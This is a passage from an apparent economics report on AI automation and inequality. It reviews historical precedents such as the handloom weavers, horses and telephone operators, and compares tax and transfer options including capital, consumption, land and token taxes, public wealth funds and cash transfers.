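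Access to the stock market doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. Applying the ownership figures that Trammell and Patel cite, we can work out who would gain if the publicly traded shares held by American households rose by $1 trillion:

| Households | Part of the gain | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $540 billion | about $400,000 |
| Next 9% | $390 billion | about $33,000 |
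| Next 40% | $60 billion | about $1,200 |
| Poorer half | $10 billion | about $150 |

The figures probably understate what ordinary savers gain, because much of their stock is in workplace pension plans, which these data don't count as share ownership. But people without savings don't have workplace pension plans either.

### What economists expect

Nearly all the economists in a survey by the job site Indeed expect AI to raise productivity over the next three years (Indeed Hiring Lab (2026)). Seventy percent expect a modest-to-moderate boost, and only 4 percent expect a transformative one. The question was about productivity, which can rise quickly while labour's share falls, and three years is too short to test forecasts of full automation.

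In June 2026 the Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman wrote that he had become somewhat less pessimistic about a shift of income from labour to capital than a few months earlier, and more sceptical of extreme scenarios (Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*). He compared himself to David Ricardo, who changed his mind in the opposite direction. Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that there was no need to worry about machines hurting workers, but by 1821 he thought they often did. But Krugman has become more worried that AI will reduce what people can earn from many skills that used to pay well. That could make wages much more unequal even if labour's share of income stopped falling.

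## What earlier economic upheavals show

Optimists about AI point out that wages are higher after two centuries of automation, while pessimists cite periods when machines or large numbers of workers made people poorer.

### Land and population before 1800

Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence uses a mechanism from the economy before about 1800. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that when wages rose, the population grew and more workers had to share the same land. Each worker then produced less, and wages fell back to subsistence. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark concluded that the average person was no better off in 1800 than 100,000 years earlier.

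England has unusually long wage records, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate how wages depended on the size of the population. The simplest version of their model is

wage = (1 − *α*) × *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^*α*

where *A* is productivity, *Z* is the amount of land, *L* is the number of workers and *α* measures how much land matters. If *α* is 0.5 and the population halves, the wage rises by 41 percent. Plagues did halve England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Productivity had apparently not improved in three centuries, so crowding alone was enough to undo the gains.

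But population growth was slow to push wages back down. By their estimates, a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so the population needed more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague. Wages could stay well above subsistence for generations. Other historians doubt that living standards were flat. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that output per person in Britain grew slowly but steadily from 1270. People may have worked more days a year, which would raise yearly output without raising the daily wage.

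Population was probably not the only thing that kept peasants poor. MIT economist Simon Johnson blames rulers for taking the gains from better medieval ploughs and spending them on cathedrals, according to the Cyprus Mail.

AGIs would crowd the labour market much faster than people did, because companies could build new ones in months. But land matters far less now. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts puts landowners' share of British income at 22 percent in 1770 and 8.5 percent in 1860 (*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, 2020). At today's resource share of 5 percent, a thousandfold expansion of workers and capital would cut wages by 29 percent. At a share of 8.5 percent it would cut them by 44 percent, and at 22 percent by 78 percent. The old trap would return in full only if land or energy became as important as farmland once was.

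### Machines in Britain, 1770 to 1850

David Ricardo, whose change of mind Krugman recalled, wrote in a letter in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that people did, nobody would demand labour. Because he had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events changed his mind, most likely the ruin of the handloom weavers, though nobody has found the moment when he changed it. They use the weavers as a warning about AI, as does a brief from the MIT Stone Center (2026).

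At first, automation made the weavers prosperous. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Yarn became plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. A weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, when a pound was worth 240 pence. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 pay was back at 75 pence, although prices had risen. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly pay bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

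Wages in Korinek and Suh's example follow the same path as the weavers', rising while machines do the neighbouring tasks and collapsing when machines can do the rest. But power looms can't explain the whole fall in weavers' pay. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, against 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, so they were also competing with each other.

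Few handloom weavers could leave the trade. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and machines already did most of the spinning. Some weavers also refused factory work because they would lose control over their hours. The number of handloom weavers stayed near its peak until the early 1830s, then fell to 43,000 by 1850.

The best-known estimate of how British workers as a whole fared is by the economic historian Robert Allen. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he reported that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

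In Allen's explanation, it was hard to replace workers with capital. He puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 in 1810. New methods made each worker more effective, as if the workforce had suddenly grown, but there were too few machines, houses and roads to go with the extra labour. Because capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from about 10 percent a year to over 20. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits raised investment from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital, and wages started to keep up with output.

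AI might not allow the same recovery, because more capital helped British workers only as long as the new machines needed people to run them.

### Did workers really fall behind?

The size of the lag depends on which estimates one believes.

| Estimate | Rise between 1780 and 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as reported by Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, as reported by Allen | 12% |
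| Real wages, with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark's figures are right, workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen rejects Clark's price index but notes that wages stall for a time even in Clark's series. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate workers' annual earnings. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their estimates or Clark's to Allen's wages, but he disputes Allen's conclusion that labour's share of income fell.

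Crafts's argument depends on which prices are used to measure wages. If cloth becomes a fifth cheaper while the price of bread and a mill worker's pay stay the same, the pay buys no more bread, but the employer must sell 25 percent more cloth to cover it. Neither the worker nor the employer gains. Measuring wages in terms of what employers sell, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen's estimates show a fall to 44 percent. Capital's share did grow, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts calls this a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

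Population growth may also have held wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues think it did, and they reject the idea that capital took most of the gains. In Allen's own simulation, the wage lag nearly disappears if the population doesn't grow. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't be the whole explanation. Crafts adds that if wages had responded to the population boom as they did in earlier centuries, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose by 12 percent.

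Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies the effects of technology on work, treats this period as a warning about AI in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Crafts calls the search for such a precedent misguided because productivity grew too slowly for the comparison, by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power added almost nothing to that growth before 1830. Both can be partly right. The average wage did not fall, so workers as a whole did not become poorer, but two generations gained little and some trades were ruined.

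Wages also don't measure everything people lost. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*. In large towns, where the new jobs were, it was 33 in the 1860s, compared with 46.5 in the countryside.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the recovery differently from Allen. They credit the new kinds of work that railways and heavy industry created from the 1830s, and more widely after 1850, along with trade unions and the spread of the vote. If they are right, more investment in AI would not be enough to raise wages unless it also created work for people.

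### How Europe pulled away from Asia

The title of UNDP's report refers to the Great Divergence, the period when Western Europe became much richer than Asia. LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) points out that AI is advancing faster than industrial machinery did. A new gap might therefore open more quickly.

The name comes from *The Great Divergence* (2000), in which the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. He thought England then pulled ahead largely because it had coal in convenient places and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas instead of using its own land.

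His critics argue that the gap opened earlier. Allen found that eighteenth-century wages in Britain and the Low Countries were already the highest in Europe and Asia, though many Chinese farmers worked their own land, so wages may understate how well they lived. If the critics are right, machines widened a gap that already existed.

India shows what machines could do to an exporter of handmade goods. Its spinners had a reputation as the world's best, and in the 1760s English and Indian weavers used similar looms. Spinning machines then cut the work needed to make the same amount of yarn from 50,000 hours by hand to 300 hours. Low wages didn't protect Indian spinners, because even if a British worker earned ten times as much as an Indian one, 300 hours of British work cost only as much as 3,000 hours of Indian work. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India's share of the world's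 manufacturing output fell from about 25 percent in 1750 to under 3 percent in 1880.

Bairoch's early figures are guesses, and part of the drop reflects the growth of industry elsewhere. Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian of India, argues that many Indian weavers survived by using cheap imported yarn, while the women who had spun by hand lost their income. India was also getting poorer relative to Britain long before mechanization. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta estimate that its income per person fell from over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 to under 15 percent in 1871.

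Politics made India's position worse. Britain had restricted imports of cotton cloth to protect its own wool and silk makers, but India under British rule could not do the same for its textile workers.

The closest parallel to AI is the uneven spread of labour-saving machines between countries. These machines were most profitable where labour was expensive, so Britain and America used power looms while poorer countries kept using handlooms. Alonso and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern for robots.

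Yet the machines also helped poorer countries catch up later. Japan bought spinning and weaving machinery, ran it with cheaper workers, and by the 1930s exported more cotton cloth than Britain. South Korea and China later grew in a similar way. Full automation would remove the advantage of cheaper workers, which makes the comparison more worrying for poor countries than it is in UNDP's version.

### Horses

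In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then replaced. Six decades of rising demand for horses did not foreshadow this decline. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as steam engines spread. Railways carried goods between cities, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors could do that work too, and by 1960 only about 3 million animals were left.

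Clark points out that there was always some wage at which employers would have kept using horses, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Barnett makes the same objection to relying on comparative advantage.

The blog post *What about the horses* replies that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital. A tractor lets a farm worker plough more land but leaves the horse with nothing to do. This explains well why engines made people richer while replacing horses, but it is less convincing for AGI, which could also drive the tractor. A commenter similarly objects that, for the cost of keeping a person alive, a firm could run an AI system that did the job better.

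*Learning more from horse employment history*, another blog post, treats the disagreement as a race between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them. In its simple model, people keep their jobs if the first improves fast enough compared with the second. If the first improves by 1.5 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, the second gains on the first by a factor of about 56 over 50 years. The rates are assumptions, but unequal growth rates would matter more in the long run than any advantage people have at the start.

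People also differ from horses in ways unrelated to productivity. They can own the machines, vote for a share of the output and choose what to buy. Horses' owners decided how many to breed and sold the animals they no longer needed. But these differences protect people's incomes rather than their wages, and they protect some people more than others because half the world's adults own almost nothing.

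The United States still has roughly 7 million horses, mostly for riding and sport, because people who want to ride a horse won't accept a motorcycle instead. That fits Imas's argument about human services, but this demand supports only a third as many horses as before.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. By 1940, AT&T had automated over half of the country's telephone network. Cities automated at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare women in cities that had automated with similar women in cities that had not. They followed women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace those who changed their names when they married.

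The change abruptly cut the number of young telephone operators in a city by 50 to 80 percent, eliminating nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Women already working as operators were hurt most. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 at the time were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than their counterparts elsewhere, and displaced women who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. In 1933 the Department of Labor reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after the change, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere.

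Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts had been. Some became typists and secretaries, while others took lower-paid work such as serving food. The limited wage data show no clear fall in pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers. Young women were less likely to find replacement work where the local economy was weak or relied heavily on manufacturing.

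This is good evidence that new work can replace an automated job within a decade or so. But AT&T's switches could do only one task, whereas AGI could also type letters, wait at tables and do whatever jobs came next. The pattern of harm also differs from what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for AI, where the youngest workers lost ground first. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could affect a larger share of the workforce, though they expect few occupations to disappear as suddenly.

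AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work of its telephone operators. According to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, so it had to reorganise around the new equipment, and automatic switches were at first profitable only in larger markets. Firms may adopt AI slowly for similar reasons. It will probably take them less than a century, though, because software agents that can use the same tools and follow the same instructions as staff would need less reorganisation.

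### Why inequality fell between 1914 and 1970

The twentieth century shows that a rich, mechanising economy can become much more equal. Using tax records, Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimated that the richest 1 percent of Americans received about 24 percent of income in 1928 and 9 percent in the mid-1970s. Other researchers find a smaller fall, but few deny that there was one. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for AI because some of the proposed causes depend on employers needing workers.

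Piketty stresses the world wars, which destroyed factories and houses, and the inflation that wiped out savings held in bonds. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that only mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of states and plague have ever greatly reduced inequality. Sweden is a problem for this view because it stayed out of both wars, yet its richest people's share of income also fell steeply.

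High taxes are another explanation. The top rate of American income tax was 91 percent for most of the 1950s, which left the rich with less to save and less reason to demand very high salaries. The effects of war and taxes are hard to separate, since governments raised rates partly to pay for the fighting and partly because voters whose sons had to fight wanted the rich to contribute too.

Unions also narrowed wage gaps. About a third of American workers belonged to one in the mid-1950s. Henry Farber and three co-authors found that unions accounted for a significant part of the fall in inequality between 1936 and 1968, mainly because they recruited low-paid workers and raised their wages.

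The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise the role of schooling in narrowing pay gaps. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to about half in 1940. Educated workers became less scarce, so their advantage in pay shrank. Goldin and Robert Margo showed that wage gaps narrowed especially fast in the 1940s, when factories competed for less skilled workers and the government controlled wages.

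Schooling and unions would lose most of their power to reduce inequality under full automation. A diploma raises pay only if employers want skilled people, and a strike works only if the employer can't run the business without the strikers. Taxes could still reduce inequality, since a government can tax profits whether or not anyone works. The fall in inequality is therefore an encouraging precedent if AI leaves people with jobs, but a much weaker one if it doesn't.

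### Which of the fears have a precedent

The clearest precedent is for inequality between countries. After 1820, industrial technology helped some countries grow much faster than others. The gap peaked about 160 years later, and cheap labour was one of the main reasons it then narrowed.

There is a partial precedent for AI widening inequality within countries. Capital's share of British income rose during industrialisation, although most of that rise may have come out of landowners' share. No past technology eliminated labour's share, and industrial countries later became more equal while they continued to mechanise.

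As far as the records show, machines have never pushed most of a country's people into absolute poverty. They did impoverish particular groups, such as handloom weavers and probably India's hand spinners. The nearest case of a general collapse is England after 1450, where population growth eliminated the wage gains of the plague years. That took well over a century and involved no new machines, but Barnett fears the same mechanism.

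British wages recovered after 1840, Japan caught up, and later generations of women found other jobs because employers still needed people. Full automation would end that need, so the lack of a precedent for mass impoverishment by machines is less reassuring than it seems.

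## Which taxes and transfers could limit inequality

If a government taxes everyone's income at a rate *t* and shares the money out equally, the gap between any two people's incomes shrinks to 1 − *t* times its old size. Average income stays the same, so the Gini coefficient also falls to 1 − *t* times its old value. For example, if two people earn $10,000 and $190,000 and the rate is 50 percent, they end up with $55,000 and $145,000.

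If full automation raised the Gini to 0.95, a tax rate of about 56 percent would lower it to 0.42, the current American level before redistribution. A rate of 34 percent would lower it to 0.63, South Africa's record. All American taxes together now take about a quarter of the country's output, and that money also has to pay for schools, hospitals and the army.

Preventing absolute poverty would take much less redistribution than limiting inequality. Paying everyone in the world $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, roughly 5 percent of the world's income by the World Inequality Lab's figures, but no government can tax the whole world to fund it.

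The payments would also have to grow with the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant. If average income started at $50,000 and grew by 18 percent a year, a fixed payment of $10,000 would fall from 20 percent of average income to 4 percent in ten years.

Today's governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. If people work 0.5 percent more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 9.5 percent when labour's share is 10 percent. Governments would then have to tax something else, and the alternatives differ in who pays and how much they slow growth.

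| Instrument | Who ends up paying | Cost to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital or its income | Owners, and workers too if lower investment reduces wages | High |
| Tax on all spending, with equal payments | People who spend more than average | Low |
| Inheritance tax | Heirs | Moderate |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Mostly landowners | Very low |
| Tax on robots or compute | The same people as a capital tax | High |
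| Tax on consumers' use of AI | People who buy AI services | Low |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever pays the taxes that buy the shares | Depends on those taxes |
| Pledges by AI firms to share huge profits | Their shareholders | Low |

### Would workers pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel argue that essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation would be a global tax on capital that takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They note, however, that a tax on consumption could equalise how much people can spend, though not how much they own.

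Albrecht replies that while labour still matters, workers would pay much of a capital tax through lower wages. If savers insist on earning at least 4 percent a year after tax and the government takes half of their profits, they will own only capital that earns at least 8 percent before tax. They will let some machines wear out without replacing them until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Workers will then have fewer machines, so they will produce and earn less. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

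We can estimate the size of this effect with the formula from the earlier discussion of capital's share, again assuming an elasticity of substitution of 2 and chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year. If the wage starts at $68,000, a 50 percent tax on profits after depreciation eventually lowers it to about $62,200. The tax raises about $4,800 per worker, so even if the government gave workers all of it, each worker would be about $1,000 worse off than without the tax.

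If capital instead loses only 5 percent of its value a year, accumulation never stops. When capital receives 89 percent of income, the same 50 percent tax raises almost three times as much per worker as the wage. Owners still earn 6.5 percent after tax, more than the 4 percent they require, so they keep adding machines.

In this example, the features that make capital accumulate explosively don't make taxing it useless, contrary to what Albrecht says. The after-tax return goes back to the minimum people need to keep saving only if accumulation eventually stops. If it never stops, owners earn more than that minimum, and a government can take part of the surplus.

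The tax would still be costly. The economist Tom Holden, whom Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes, points out that a capital tax today lowers the level of output, but would lower its growth rate if capital were essentially the only input. Trammell and Patel agree. In the example, capital earns about 11 percent a year in the long run. In the standard model of saving, the economy grows at the after-tax return minus the 4 percent that savers want for waiting:

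| Tax on capital income | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 56% | 0.8% |
| 64% | about zero |

A 56 percent tax would bring the Gini down to 0.42 but almost stop growth. A 30 percent tax would at first fund payments a little over half as large, but after about 22 years its payments would be larger than those from the 56 percent tax.

Albrecht's objection is strongest when people still earn wages and capital wears out quickly, while Trammell and Patel's case is strongest when wages hardly matter and capital keeps earning high returns. A government would not know exactly when its economy had moved from the first situation to the second, and a high capital tax introduced too early could reduce the wages most people still lived on.

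### Taxing spending instead of saving

A consumption tax avoids much of this problem. Suppose someone has $100 and can either spend it now or invest it until it doubles. If the government takes half of all spending, they can buy goods worth $50 now or $100 later, so waiting still doubles what they get. If it takes half of investment profits instead, they can buy goods worth $100 now or $150 later, so waiting increases what they get by only half.

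Korinek and Lockwood conclude that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue if AI displaces labour while people still account for most consumption. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the government shares the revenue equally, this benefits people who spend less than average. In an economy without labour where nobody could avoid the tax, an extremely high rate would make everyone's consumption almost equal without discouraging saving.

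But a tax that took 56 percent of all spending would add $127 to the price of goods worth $100, so people would be strongly tempted to avoid it by buying on the black market or abroad. They might also waste time making things at home that businesses could make more cheaply. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on some goods to offset these problems. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, would tax good houses in desirable places, health care and luxuries such as yachts.

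A consumption tax also takes little each year from owners who reinvest nearly everything. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added to their essay that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would still let all capital become concentrated in the long run. If the rate rose with spending, the rich might put off spending until a government lowered it.

Korinek and Lockwood study an extreme version of this problem, in which AI systems absorb most of what they produce and people consume little of it. They compare the best tax to harvesting a growing tree. Cutting too much now leaves less to cut later, so the right rate depends on how impatient people are. If people value consumption next year 4 percent less than consumption now, the government should take about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year. Under a different assumption about how people trade present against future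 consumption, the rate is about 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood assume that owners need no encouragement to invest, so their 4 percent rate is a poor guide to the right tax on human savers.

### Inheritances, land and monopoly profits

Trammell and Patel think a tax on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest using some of the revenue to add to small inheritances.

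But the rate of an inheritance tax would have to be very high. In the earlier example, the two families' fortunes grow at 9 and 5 percent a year. If the richer family's fortune passes to heirs every 30 years, the tax would have to take 70 percent of it each time to stop the gap from widening. If people lived longer and fortunes passed on every 60 years, the rate would have to be 91 percent. A yearly tax of 4 percent on the faster-growing fortune would have the same effect.

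The best-known proposal for a yearly tax is half as high. In a 2024 report for the G20, a group of large economies, the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. He estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. The G20's finance ministers agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich but did not adopt the minimum. In France, the lower house passed a similar tax on fortunes above €100 million in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it that June.

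A government can tax land without reducing its supply, because landowners can't make less of it or move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood extend this argument to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and monopoly profits. In theory, a government could take almost all the income from these sources without reducing output. In practice, it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

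Land taxes may fall partly on people other than landowners. Martin Feldstein argued in *The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent* (1977) that people saving for retirement would respond to such a tax by buying less land and more machines. More machines lower the return on capital, so capital owners would share the burden and land might keep much of its price. This effect should be weaker under full automation, because extra machines would hardly lower the return.

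Resource income limits what these taxes can raise. If natural resources earned 5 percent of all income and the government shared out the whole 5 percent equally, a Gini of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.90. If land and resources became the bottleneck, as Barnett expects, taxing them could reduce inequality much more.

### Robots, compute and tokens

Taxes on AI can fall on the machines, the computing power or what the AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots or chips as long as people still do most of the consuming. These are capital taxes, which discourage investment, and they fall more heavily on useful machines than on other capital. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, through an ordinary sales or value-added tax. An extra tax on the AI that schedules a bakery's deliveries, for example, would push the bakery towards a more wasteful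 way of delivering bread.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how AI could erode tax revenue, argues for a token tax, which would charge AI companies according to how much customers use their models. According to the paper, use is easy to audit, and the tax would raise money wherever customers are. It would also probably hold back innovation less than other robot taxes.

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality only temporarily. In their model, AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, while the chips and robots it runs on become scarce and earn nearly all the income. They therefore favour taxing capital, including chips and robots, or giving everyone a share of it. But they deliberately leave out how savers would respond to a tax, so their model doesn't show how much of this income a government could safely take. Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and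 Patel about how savers would respond.

Korinek and Stiglitz have argued that a tax on robots and other technology that replaces workers could push inventors towards tools that help workers. Such a tax stops having this effect once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) used a separate model and found that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

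In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. The policy is known as a "robot tax", but it doesn't charge companies for owning robots. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), empirical work suggests the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

AI profits might be too small at first to compensate the workers who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. The builders' wages grow faster than the economy, while the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall. If one company controls AI, its early profits are smaller than those workers' losses, so the government must tax the builders as well as the profits to compensate the workers. Later, taxing profits is enough. The model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so it leaves out any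 output lost because taxed builders work less.

### Owning a share instead of taxing it

A public fund could own shares and pay everyone an equal dividend. If all income came from capital and the fund owned 56 percent of it, the Gini would fall from 0.95 to 0.42, the same as with a 56 percent tax whose revenue was shared equally. Korinek and Lockwood favor such funds as insurance, because dividends would stay modest if AI disappoints but would rise without a new law if it transforms the economy.

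Norway's government fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, more than 20 times the country's share of the world's population. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government plans to spend about 3 percent of it a year, or over $10,000 per Norwegian, through its budget rather than paying it to individuals. Alaska's fund has paid residents directly since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 each a year. Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that these payments did not reduce overall employment, though part-time work increased.

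Both funds began with oil money, which is hard to repeat with AI. A government that wants shares in AI companies must tax someone to buy them, take them from their owners or receive them as a gift. If it pays the market price, it can earn more than other investors only by choosing better shares, because the price already includes the profits investors expect.

Another version, universal basic capital, would give the shares to individuals. Growiec and colleagues write that people should not be able to sell them, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. On Patel's podcast, Imas said that nobody knows which companies will win and that shares wouldn't help someone who loses a job within six months.

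Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of an AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. The share's value would depend on the price of compute, and governments or companies would have to keep replacing chips that lose about 30 percent of their value a year. A state that owned data centres and shared the rent would also have to pay for replacement chips.

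The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limiting how many robots and chips companies may build and auctioning permits for them. The state would pay the revenue to its citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax that companies pay in advance, which makes it harder to evade. The limits would slow growth by design.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, instead proposed that AI companies commit now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's output. That is over $1 trillion a year, more than any company has ever earned. Such a promise costs little today, but companies can change their rules. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, then dropped the limit when it reorganised in 2025. The foundation that controls it has no duty to divide the proceeds of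 its 26 percent stake equally among the world's people.

### When capital can leave

Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. She then reinvests all her profits in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital after about eight years (Trammell and Patel give a rougher figure of around a decade). If it earns 100 percent, the low-tax country has three times as much by the end of the first year. The high-tax country soon has only a small share of her capital, even though none of its factories have moved.

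Equipment that wears out quickly would speed this up. An investor whose chips lost 30 percent of their value a year could reach a two-to-one split in little more than a year by replacing them all in the low-tax country, even without profits to invest.

Full automation would also remove the main reason for businesses to stay in countries that tax them heavily. A factory now needs workers, often with particular skills, but robot factories could run almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Tax havens now have small economies, so large countries can pressure them easily. In 2010 the United States did this by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. Trammell and Patel fear that a country that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow all the countries that tried to punish it.

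A government can avoid some of these problems by taxing its residents on all their capital, including what they hold abroad. People move less readily than money, but the government must know what they own in other countries. More than 100 countries now exchange information about bank accounts automatically. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in less than ten years.

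A government can also tax companies based on where their customers are. If a company made 10 percent of its sales in a country, it would pay tax there on 10 percent of its profits, and moving its robots abroad would not change that tax. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar plan by the finance scholar Mark Garman, which bases companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales.

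In 2021 more than 130 governments backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals, and many countries began to apply it in 2024. The United States never adopted the rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include most of the largest AI companies, from its main provisions. The agreement shows that countries can coordinate on taxing companies, but only with a large exemption and at a rate far below what Trammell and Patel's tax would need.

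### Paying people in other countries

Even if every government divided its country's income equally, the gaps between countries would remain. Growiec and colleagues point out that if foreigners own the AI a country uses, its people may become more equal only because the profits go abroad, which leaves them poorer on average.

A country that buys AI services from abroad could tax those purchases. But if they came to 5 percent of its output, a 20 percent tax would raise only 1 percent of output. Powerful countries may also object. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

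Otherwise, poor countries would depend on voluntary aid from rich ones. Rich countries' official aid came to about $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33 percent of their income, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That was less than half the 0.7 percent target the United Nations set in 1970. Aid fell by about 7 percent in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, and the OECD expected a further fall of 9 to 17 percent in 2025. In July 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency.

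Money is not the main obstacle to ending extreme poverty, even now. Giving each of the world's 811 million extremely poor people $3 a day would cost about $890 billion a year in international dollars. Because prices are lower in poor countries, the cost in ordinary dollars would probably be less than half that, about what rich countries would give if they met the target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on aid.

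Nobody would be obliged to pay people in countries without AI firms. A global capital tax could raise the money, but governments would also have to agree to send some of it abroad, and the minimum tax on companies doesn't commit them to that. Countries could instead buy shares in the world's companies in advance, but the poorest lack the savings to do so.

### What happens when people receive cash

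Researchers have tested regular cash payments in rich and poor countries. In one of the largest American trials, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group. Altman helped to fund the trial.

In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly to about 23,000 people. Some received about 75 cents a day, promised for 12 years. After two years, recipients were not working less overall, and many had moved from wage work to their own small businesses. In another Kenyan trial, Dennis Egger and colleagues found that each dollar given to poor households raised local output by about $2.50, while prices rose by about 0.1 percent.

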